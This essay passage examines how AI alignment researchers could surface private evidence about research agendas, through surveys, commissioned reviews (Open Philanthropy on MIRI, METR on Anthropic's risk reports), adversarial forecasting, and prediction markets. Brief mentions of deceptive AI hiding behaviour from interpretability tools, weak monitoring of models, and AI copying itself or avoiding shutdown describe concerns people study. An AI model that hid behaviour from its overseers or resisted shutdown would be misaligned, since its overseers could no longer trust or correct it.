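The survey reveals much less about information cascades, which hide the evidence behind people's opinions rather than the opinions themselves. Interpretability ranked near the top in spring 2024, about a year before Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders. Respondents had rated interpretability as a whole, so those results don't show that they were wrong, but even honest ratings of the field could not have warned anyone about a particular method within it.

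Respondents were more pessimistic about the field than about its most popular topics. They generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible and prestigious, and interpret the results as support for neglected approaches. AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches, which is a reason for some caution about that interpretation. Respondents may also have favoured these two areas because they thought them the best of a weak set.

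One LessWrong commenter suspected that the sample was mostly junior people with time to spare. The organisers replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Both could be right, since a funded researcher with 18 months' experience is still fairly junior. Anonymity is also easy to break in a field this small. Men outnumbered women about nine to one in the sample, and 18% of respondents were helping to lead an organisation. If the two traits are unrelated, only two or three respondents were women in such a role, and a few more details would be enough to identify one of them.

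The same team also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, and these respondents guessed the movement's priorities wrong. They expected it to rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but it preferred global health, animal welfare and work on choosing between causes. The organisers noticed that the predictions matched the movement's funding better than its opinions did. People may have inferred their peers' beliefs from where the money went, much as Carol infers evidence from choices.

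### A field that misjudged itself

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, found larger errors among researchers in natural language processing (NLP). They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
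| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most recent work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Language models could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |

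Some of these gaps probably come from people guessing near the middle when they weren't sure, which leads them to underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. Such guessing can't explain the result on explainable models (models built so that people can follow how they reach an answer), where the survey did uncover hidden doubt about a research direction. Opinion was evenly split, but respondents expected critics to be clearly outnumbered.

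Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who said they were completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. The sample also leaned towards Americans, academics and Twitter users, so part of the apparent misjudgement may come from who answered. But Michael and colleagues found that the share of industry researchers who agreed that the field should draw more on other disciplines was also higher than respondents had predicted for the field as a whole.

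They ask why so little work with other disciplines was happening when 82% wanted more of it, and suggest that few people know how to get useful results from it. If they're right, revealing the hidden majority wouldn't draw much more attention to this work, because the obstacle is practical.

One result from the survey is also a reason for caution about the surprisingly popular method. Half of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP. This was a much larger share than respondents had predicted, so the method would favour that view. Language models have since improved greatly without such representations. The question is still open because it covers any important problem in NLP, but the surprisingly popular answer looks less plausible now than it did in 2022.

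### Ranking 105 research areas

A funder needs more detail than a general preference for interpretability. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide that detail in *Expert Survey*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They worried that without such guidance, funders and newcomers will follow the most visible labs and the prevailing paradigms, which is close to herding. They invited 515 researchers and got anonymous answers from 53.

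Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's promise.

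The 546 assessments covered 105 areas, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas from the ranking because they had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, averaged 5 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. If one more person had rated its importance at 3, its overall score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.13, into a tie for fourth place. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Practical evaluation and monitoring took most of the top places, and traditional machine learning theory did badly.

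The choice of respondents is a bigger problem for finding hidden evidence. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, and asked them to rate areas that matched their expertise. This makes sense for getting informed answers, but someone who tried an area for three weeks, got nowhere and left would have no key paper and might not claim expertise. Such people hold much of the private negative evidence. Anonymity also prevented O'Brien and colleagues from checking whether respondents had favoured their own areas, as they acknowledge.

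### How the leaders' survey lost some of its independence

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three of the 59 said the community should put "more" or "much more" of its resources into work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. This was the strongest agreement on any risk. Respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into work on takeover by misaligned AI.

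After the organisers posted the results on the EA Forum, a critic there described how this kind of agreement can arise. Organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos in which prominent members of the group argue for a particular priority, then poll the same people and announce that the field's leaders agree. According to the critic, several widely read memos for the summit had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put them on the reading list.

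The organiser who replied conceded that some talks and popular memos had emphasised that risk, and that some people had read the memos before answering. But the organiser thought that many respondents had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, and that many had considered the question long before. The organiser also pointed out that the team had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes instead of its own choices, and that attendees had voted heavily for memos on risks from aligned AI.

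That last point rebuts the charge that the organisers steered the result, but it doesn't make the responses independent. People who see a list ranked by votes learn what their peers favour before they respond, much like those who saw the counts in Chupilkin's experiment.

For the memos to have created the majority, at least 14 of the 43 supporters would have had to change their answers because of them, which would be a large effect. The memos may have persuaded people with good arguments, but then the survey measured how convincing a few memos were rather than what 59 people had separately concluded. The organiser didn't have full data on who had read what. Comparing answers from before and after the memos went out would help show how much influence they had, and sending the survey out before the reading list would have avoided the question.

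### A private panel and a public vote

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, first asked 14 researchers to answer 14 questions privately on an 11-point scale. CaML then added a question, clarified the wording and posted the questions as polls open to everyone on the EA Forum, where people could give their reasons in public. The open polls received 1,444 votes across the 15 questions.

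The groups disagreed most about s-risks (risks of enormous amounts of suffering). On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards agreeing that extra work on s-risks is more important than extra work on existential risks (+1.2), while the public voters leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). Most public voters (84%) also thought that deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly divided.

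Privacy may not explain the differences, because the groups contained different people. One commenter counted about five of the fourteen panellists as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital minds, and at least two more as focused on suffering. CaML agreed that its panel leaned that way. To measure the effect of privacy, someone would have to randomly assign half of one group of researchers to answer privately and the other half to answer in public. That experiment would be cheap to run in a field with a few hundred willing respondents.

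Privacy may also matter less in alignment than the theory suggests. The *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewer quoted many participants by name and still found more opposition to standard views than expected. Participants listed too little independent thought among the community's mistakes. But people who agree to such an interview are probably more comfortable with disagreement than most, and nobody from MIRI was available.

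### Hiding names and votes on LessWrong

Each vote on a forum post is like an answer to a small survey, but voters normally see the author's name and the current score first. In 2009 the LessWrong user Marcello released a browser script that hid both, in the post *LessWrong anti-kibitzer*. LessWrong later built the feature into its settings. About ten years after the original post, Marcello updated the script for the redesigned site in *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer* and explained that it was meant to help people judge ideas by their content instead of their author or popularity. The new version replaced usernames with coloured bars so readers could still follow who was replying to whom.

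An early user reported finding good arguments in comments by people they had been too quick to dismiss as trolls. Others objected, and one pointed out that a respected name can make a reader take seriously an opinion they would otherwise reject. This person thought that hiding scores was probably more useful than hiding names. That seems right to me, because a name can be evidence of how much someone knows, whereas a score mostly reflects the reactions of earlier readers, who had seen the score too.

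The script works only for people who choose to use it, and the total doesn't distinguish their votes from everyone else's. Since a few recognisably independent choices can correct a wrong cascade, a forum could show a separate score from people who voted without seeing the total.

### Whether anyone changed course

No funder or research team is clearly known to have changed direction because of one of these surveys. AE Studio came closest, saying that the mismatch over alignment and capabilities work was especially interesting for its own agenda and that it would follow up on the implications. CaML said it would put more emphasis on why non-human suffering matters after finding the community divided on the subject. Both were using their own surveys to refine work they already wanted to do.

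O'Brien and colleagues advised funders to support independent tests of dangerous capabilities. But Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had already invited proposals on evaluating AI capabilities by April 2025, the month before the survey results came out. Later growth in that area would therefore be weak evidence that the survey had an effect.

The lack of influence may be partly because most of the questions were about opinions. A funder who learns that researchers like evaluations has learned something the researchers could have guessed. Rohrer and colleagues anonymously surveyed scientists about something less visible, whether they had lost confidence in their own findings.

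Alignment researchers could answer similar questions about their experiments. In 2024, for instance, someone could have asked interpretability researchers whether they had tried SAEs on a practical task, what simpler method they had compared them with, and which had done better. A year before the negative results came out, a few dozen anonymous answers might have shown whether teams had failed without publishing or had never tried.

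## Hostile and independent reviews of research agendas

A commissioned critic can ask to see the failed experiments, question the people who ran them and write up the case against the work, whereas a survey only collects short, unchecked answers to preset questions. The commission also protects the critic's reputation, because finding faults looks less disloyal when the critic was hired to do it.

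### Reviewing a paper and reviewing an agenda

The main question in a review of a research agenda is whether anyone should be working on the topic at all. Editors don't ask this in ordinary peer review, where reviewers read one manuscript and decide whether its claims are correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Those reviewers also rarely see anything the authors left out.

Suppose an agenda reduces risk only if the research succeeds (60%), does so before anyone builds dangerous systems (50%), and produces something AI companies can use (40%). It then has a 12% chance of reducing risk. A run of excellent papers might raise the chance that the research succeeds to 90%, and the total to 18%. If a critic shows that companies have only a 10% chance of being able to use the results, the original total falls to 3%, even if the critic finds no error in any paper. An agenda can therefore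 pass peer review for years while the case for working on it is weak.

A critic who is paid to find faults can find something wrong with almost any agenda. Suppose an agenda is equally likely to be good or bad, and the critic reports a serious fault in 95% of bad agendas but also in 80% of good ones. A damning report then barely changes the odds. Paying critics only when a third party confirms the fault gives them less reason to pad their reports, so a damning report is much stronger evidence that the agenda is bad.

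| What earns the reward | Reports a fault in a bad agenda | Reports a fault in a good agenda | Odds that the agenda is bad after a fault | Odds that it is good after no fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any fault | 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A fault that a third party confirms | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

When a very hostile critic finds no flaws in a research agenda, that is strong evidence in its favor, but few critics would want to report finding none.

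A hostile critic who reads only published papers can point out that people have misread them, or that most of an agenda's followers joined without evidence of their own. The critic needs access to unpublished work to reveal private evidence, such as an abandoned pilot.

The people who understand a research agenda well enough to judge it have often worked on it or with its researchers, so they may share the assumptions that most need checking. Complete outsiders don't have this problem, but the team can fairly reply that they misunderstood the agenda. The team can also ignore a critique unless a funder or someone in authority expects a response.

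### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI's main work was still agent foundations, highly theoretical research on how to design AI systems that reason reliably. Open Philanthropy found the work unusually hard to assess, because few people outside MIRI had the background to judge it.

MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help show what an additional hire might contribute. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews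 from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, the advisers and grant-makers met for a day to compare their impressions.

The reviewers also saw private work. One of the papers was an unpublished draft. The fifth item, a result on "logical induction", was not yet written up, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

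Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One paper was a clear exception, and reviewers disagreed about another. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought the total output was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

Its judgement of the agenda was separate and more tentative. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, though some thought versions of the research could be very valuable. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning still dominates AI and has advanced enormously, which makes that condition look much more likely than it did then.

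Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names, along with the reviews by advisers who agreed to publication. For the agenda, it gave only its broad conclusions and promised details later, and its lead on technical safety research explained more of the thinking the following year. Until then, outsiders could check the judgement of the papers in detail but had to take the judgement of the agenda mostly on trust, although the agenda mattered more for deciding what researchers should work on.

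### A bad review that MIRI had predicted

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews contained little information about its progress. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed by 95% of agendas that have made no progress and by 90% of those that have, an unimpressed review raises the odds of no progress by only about 6%.

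An agenda is difficult to criticise when its supporters expect bad reviews whether or not the work is good. Still, it was better to predict this beforehand than to offer it as an excuse afterwards, and Open Philanthropy took the prediction seriously enough to publish it. It said it saw no compelling way to measure progress beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI and other researchers. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That fits the idea that the work takes a long time to appreciate, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, which was part of the reason Open Philanthropy had avoided older papers.

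The two organisations also misunderstood each other about the process. MIRI had expected the advisers to need technical discussions with its staff before they could see why the papers mattered, so it was surprised that the decision relied heavily on the advisers' reviews. Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction. MIRI had also submitted a paper meant to appeal to academics, which Open Philanthropy left out. Agreeing at the start on how much weight each review would carry would have avoided some of this.

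MIRI answered its critics in written comments on the reviews, and used the exchange in that year's fundraising appeal to explain how its approach differed from others in AI safety. It had good reason to engage, with a large grant at stake and a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI money partly because its senior staff had spent time on the review, and called this part of the reasoning a "participation grant". Paying organisations for the time they spend being reviewed could make others more willing to let critics examine their work.

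### What happened to the money

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. The review therefore directly affected attention to agent foundations, which is rare among the remedies alignment researchers have tried.

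The grant still helped MIRI grow. MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest ever and said that, with a recent $300,000 donation, the grant would help double its research team again. Open Philanthropy supported work it doubted because it thought that its own assessment might be wrong, that the field benefited from unusual approaches, and that MIRI had done a lot to draw attention to alignment in the first place.

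Open Philanthropy also chose the amount partly for the message it would send. Other donors can see a grant much more easily than the reasons for it, so they may take a large one as an endorsement, just as Bob learns from Ann's choice. By publishing its doubts with the grant, Open Philanthropy let donors see the evidence behind its action. Funders could do this more often, and it takes little extra work once they have done the assessment.

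The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half its budget. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to the figure Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. The main reason for the grant was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed MIRI's logical induction work very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less about appearing to favour MIRI's approach.

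One enthusiastic review seems like weak evidence for such a large increase. Under the assumptions above, a reviewer is impressed by 10% of agendas that have made progress and 5% of those that haven't, so one favourable review doubles the odds of progress. But Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen reviewers. If twelve reviewers each independently have a 5% chance of being impressed by an agenda that has made no progress, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be.

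There are two good replies to this objection. First, the new reviewer was judging the result that had been confidential in 2016, which MIRI considered better than its older work and which no outsider had reviewed. The review was therefore more than another attempt to get a good verdict on the same papers. Second, Open Philanthropy didn't claim that the review had settled the matter. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's work had a meaningful chance of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert is better evidence of such a chance than of an agenda being good on average, and a funder spreading money across many agendas can reasonably back a long shot.

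The grant was for general support, so MIRI could also spend it on the private research it began in 2017 and later scaled back. The reviewers had assessed agent foundations, so donors could learn little about this newer work from their judgement. An agenda review can go out of date years before the grant that followed it ends.

### Critiques without a commission

Most criticism of alignment agendas comes from people who write it on their own initiative. They need no funder's permission and can target the most popular agendas. But they usually lack access to unpublished work, and the researchers they criticise have no obligation to reply.

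The Shallow Review lists such critiques beside the work they criticise. Its entry on reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithm, has eight critiques, including *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. A newcomer considering a topic can therefore find the case against it in a few minutes, which is useful in a field where enthusiasm spreads quickly.

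These entries have a line for critiques but none for replies, although Arb Research lists a link labelled "defense" among the critiques of OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader therefore can't tell whether researchers have refuted a criticism, accepted it or never read it. The number of critiques also doesn't show much about an agenda's quality, because critics probably write most about the agendas that many people already follow. The review lists eight general critiques of iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs through training, and estimates that more than 500 people work on it, far more than on reverse engineering.

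One of the eight critiques of reverse engineering is Google DeepMind's account of why it changed direction. Its interpretability team knew about its own failed experiments and could move its own staff, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to act. An outside critic has neither that knowledge nor that authority. Each team could make a simple improvement by keeping a public page of the main objections to its agenda, with a short reply to each and a note of any resulting change.

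### METR and Anthropic's unpublished evidence

Some of the best recent evidence about outside reviewers' access to private information comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR was judging claims about the safety of particular models, not whether a research agenda deserved attention, but outside reviewers have the same problem in both cases because much of the evidence is private.

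In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

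The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful critic with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, just as readers of scientific papers are misled when negative results go unpublished (the file drawer problem).

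Access varied between METR's reviews, and so did the subject, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the extra evidence mattered.

| METR's review | What METR could see | What it concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026, on AI automating research | The report and some additional private material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, mostly because of the models' limited abilities |
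| November 2026, on AI automating research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In response to METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic planned changes to its public report. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version covering the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see both the criticism and Anthropic's response. In its review of the later report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the company about the level of risk but disputed part of its case.

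Anthropic kept more of the evidence secret when it gave METR greater access. In October, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or block its publication, but did neither. In November, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of this evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have read it differently.

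METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Alignment organisations that keep their results private, as MIRI did, could offer the same right to any outsiders who are shown those results.

Readers of such a review still get a verdict without most of the evidence, so deferring to METR carries the same risk as copying Ann. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a related objection. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to treat outside review as checking whether a company has met a standard. Cotra argues that a field can't develop such standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

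METR's independence is also in dispute. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. The last point is the most serious because METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR's May review is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic tells it, but the review can't show whether METR would be as blunt if Anthropic's future were at stake.

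### Whether structured argument changes minds

A good critique still has to change somebody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether arguments change people's minds about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The arguments were about the size of a risk rather than the merits of a research agenda, but they involved many of the same disagreements.

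The first test was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

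Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for some of this. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

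The second test fixed several of these problems. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

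| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but most of that came from one group's modest change. In odds, the worried group's median fell from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times. If both groups had started from the same place, their evidence would have to differ by more than six of Carol's 70% signals to produce a 208-fold difference. The change over eight weeks amounts to about half of one such signal. Many participants also said that the project's arguments weren't what had changed their views.

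The groups had different starting assumptions, and misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried participants gave such arguments more weight and thought the arrival of a more intelligent species was a better guide. Sharing hidden evidence can't resolve this kind of disagreement if neither side is hiding much.

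The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from peers is reasonable, but a group whose members are all waiting for each other to change their minds may not respond to new evidence for a long time.

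Later results don't clearly show which side should have deferred to the other. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all questions with known answers, the groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risk.

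Scientists elsewhere report somewhat better experiences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory, but many better understood when each side's theory applied. These collaborations often produce new experiments, so people have more than arguments to respond to.

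Before a review of an alignment agenda begins, the critic and the team could agree on an experiment and say what each result would mean for staffing. Open Philanthropy did part of this in 2016, when it told MIRI that renewing its grant in two years would probably require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for agent foundations, impressive machine learning results, or some other new benefit.

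## Prediction markets and forecasts on research

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated claim comes true. If a share pays 1, a price of 0.70 means traders collectively put the probability at roughly 70%. Anyone with better evidence can profit by trading until the price reflects it, and everyone else can see the new price. A researcher with a failed pilot can register doubt about an agenda this way in a minute, while reviewing the agenda would take an expert days or weeks.

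### How one trade reveals a belief

An ordinary betting market needs two people who disagree to trade at about the same time, which is unlikely on an obscure research question. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes an alternative in which a program always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. The market then works with a single trader, and a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than one would.

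Let y be the number of shares sold so far that pay 1 if the claim is true, and n the number that pay 1 if it is false. The program keeps track of

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The current price of a share in the claim being true is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price.

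Suppose b is 100 and the price starts at 50%. A researcher whose pilot worked thinks the claim is 70% likely. Moving the price to 70% takes 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85 shares, and raises C from 69 to 120, so the shares cost about 51. The researcher makes a profit of 34 if the claim comes true, because the shares then pay 85, and loses the 51 if it doesn't. By the researcher's own estimate, the expected profit is about 8, and moving the price anywhere else would earn less.

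| Price after the trade | Shares bought | Cost | Expected profit at a credence of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 41 | 22 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 85 | 51 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 139 | 92 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 220 | 161 | −7.1 |

The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or about 69 here, however many people trade. The LessWrong post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the sponsor pays for information. Everyone else then gets that information free, which the post presents as a drawback but which is an advantage for a field trying to break a cascade.

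Paying for new evidence through a prediction market is expensive. If a pilot costs $5,000 of someone's time and gives one 70% signal, the market's liquidity parameter b has to be about $61,000 before a trader's expected profit covers the pilot, and the sponsor could lose up to $42,000. A small market can collect evidence that people already have, but it won't pay enough to cover the pilot.

### Why traders are less likely to cascade

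Carol joined a direction despite her failed pilot because joining cost her the same however many people had already joined. In a market, earlier trades would have changed the price. If Ann and Bob both have favourable signals, Ann moves the price to 70% and Bob moves it to 84%. Carol's unfavourable signal lowers her estimate to 70%, so she sells until the price falls to match it and expects to make about 7. With a favourable signal, she would buy until the price reached 93%. Either way, Dan can tell from her trade what her pilot found.

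Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that price changes prevent herding when traders are unsure only about how some event affects an asset's value. If they are also unsure whether the event happened, they may herd, but prices can stay accurate because the market discounts trades made while herding. Herding can distort prices more when traders are also unsure how good each other's information is. In alignment, traders would often be unsure about all three: whether a company has run the decisive experiment, what it found, and whether the person buying shares is well informed.

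Traders also earn less for dissenting as other traders grow more confident. If the price is 99%, a trader with one unfavourable signal would move it only to 97.7% and expect to earn 0.6. That gives Bob little reason to run his pilot, so he might skip it here too.

### Pledges that count only if enough others join

Researchers deciding whether to join a research direction don't face a price that rises with its popularity. A prize-winning answer to LessWrong's 2019 questions pointed to another mechanism. *Up-Cascaded Wisdom of the Crowd* (Cong and Xiao, 2017) had studied it in crowdfunding where supporters pledge money to a project and get it back if the project misses its target.

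Suppose Ann and Bob have both declined to join a direction, and Carol's pilot succeeded. In the simple model, she puts the chance that the direction is good at 43%, so she stays out, as does everyone after her. Now suppose commitments take effect only if six of ten people sign up, and people sign only if their own evidence is favourable. If Carol signs, the seven people after her will supply the other five signatures 65% of the time if the direction is good, but only 3% of the time if it is bad. If the project goes ahead, the odds that the direction is good are nearly ten to one. If it doesn't, Carol has lost nothing by signing, and Dan has learned from her signature that her pilot succeeded.

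Someone with an unfavourable signal still has a reason not to sign, because their signature could help push through a project they expect to fail. But once support has built up, later people may sign regardless of their own evidence. Cong and Xiao (2024) find, in the published version of *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation*, that early supporters effectively leave the decision to a later "gatekeeper", and that people no longer herd on rejections but can still herd on joining. They also show that the crowd uses its information efficiently if it is large enough, which offers little reassurance for a field with a few hundred people. The design looks useful for rescuing neglected directions, but much less useful for slowing a rush into a popular one such as SAEs.

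### What replication markets add to a survey

The best evidence on research markets comes from large replication projects in the social sciences. Before the results came out, researchers predicted in a survey which findings would replicate, then traded on them with tokens that the organisers later converted into money. A program using Hanson's formula set the prices. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these studies, covering 103 findings, and counted a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%.

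| Forecasting study | Findings | Share that replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreber and colleagues, 2015 (psychology) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 (economics) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 (*Nature* and *Science* papers) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Forsell and colleagues, 2019 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
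| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The seven-point difference overall could be luck. The markets look better on a finer measure, the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.38 for prices and 0.42 for survey averages. That gap is statistically significant, but the traders had already thought about each finding once for the survey, which may explain some of it. Prices and survey averages were also closely correlated, at 0.85, so a funder could get most of the benefit from a survey with far less work.

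Traders were more accurate when they predicted that a finding would fail to replicate. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, while about a third of those they expected to succeed also failed. Gordon and colleagues warn that some of the failures may have been false negatives, since two of the replication projects had limited statistical power.

It is less clear how much private evidence these markets brought out. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%. (A p-value, which is printed in the paper, is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Someone who bet on this pattern alone would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compares p-values with trading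 directly. The market's opening prices, which the organisers set from p-values, were right 76% of the time. The final prices were right 69% of the time, and a plain survey 72%. Trading evidently didn't improve accuracy, though the sample was small.

In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 39 participants forecast the results of testing 22 new hypotheses in social science. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports little evidence that they could do so accurately. Its explanations include the small sample and the lack of original p-values, which untested ideas don't have. An alignment market would usually be closer to this case than to a market on replications.

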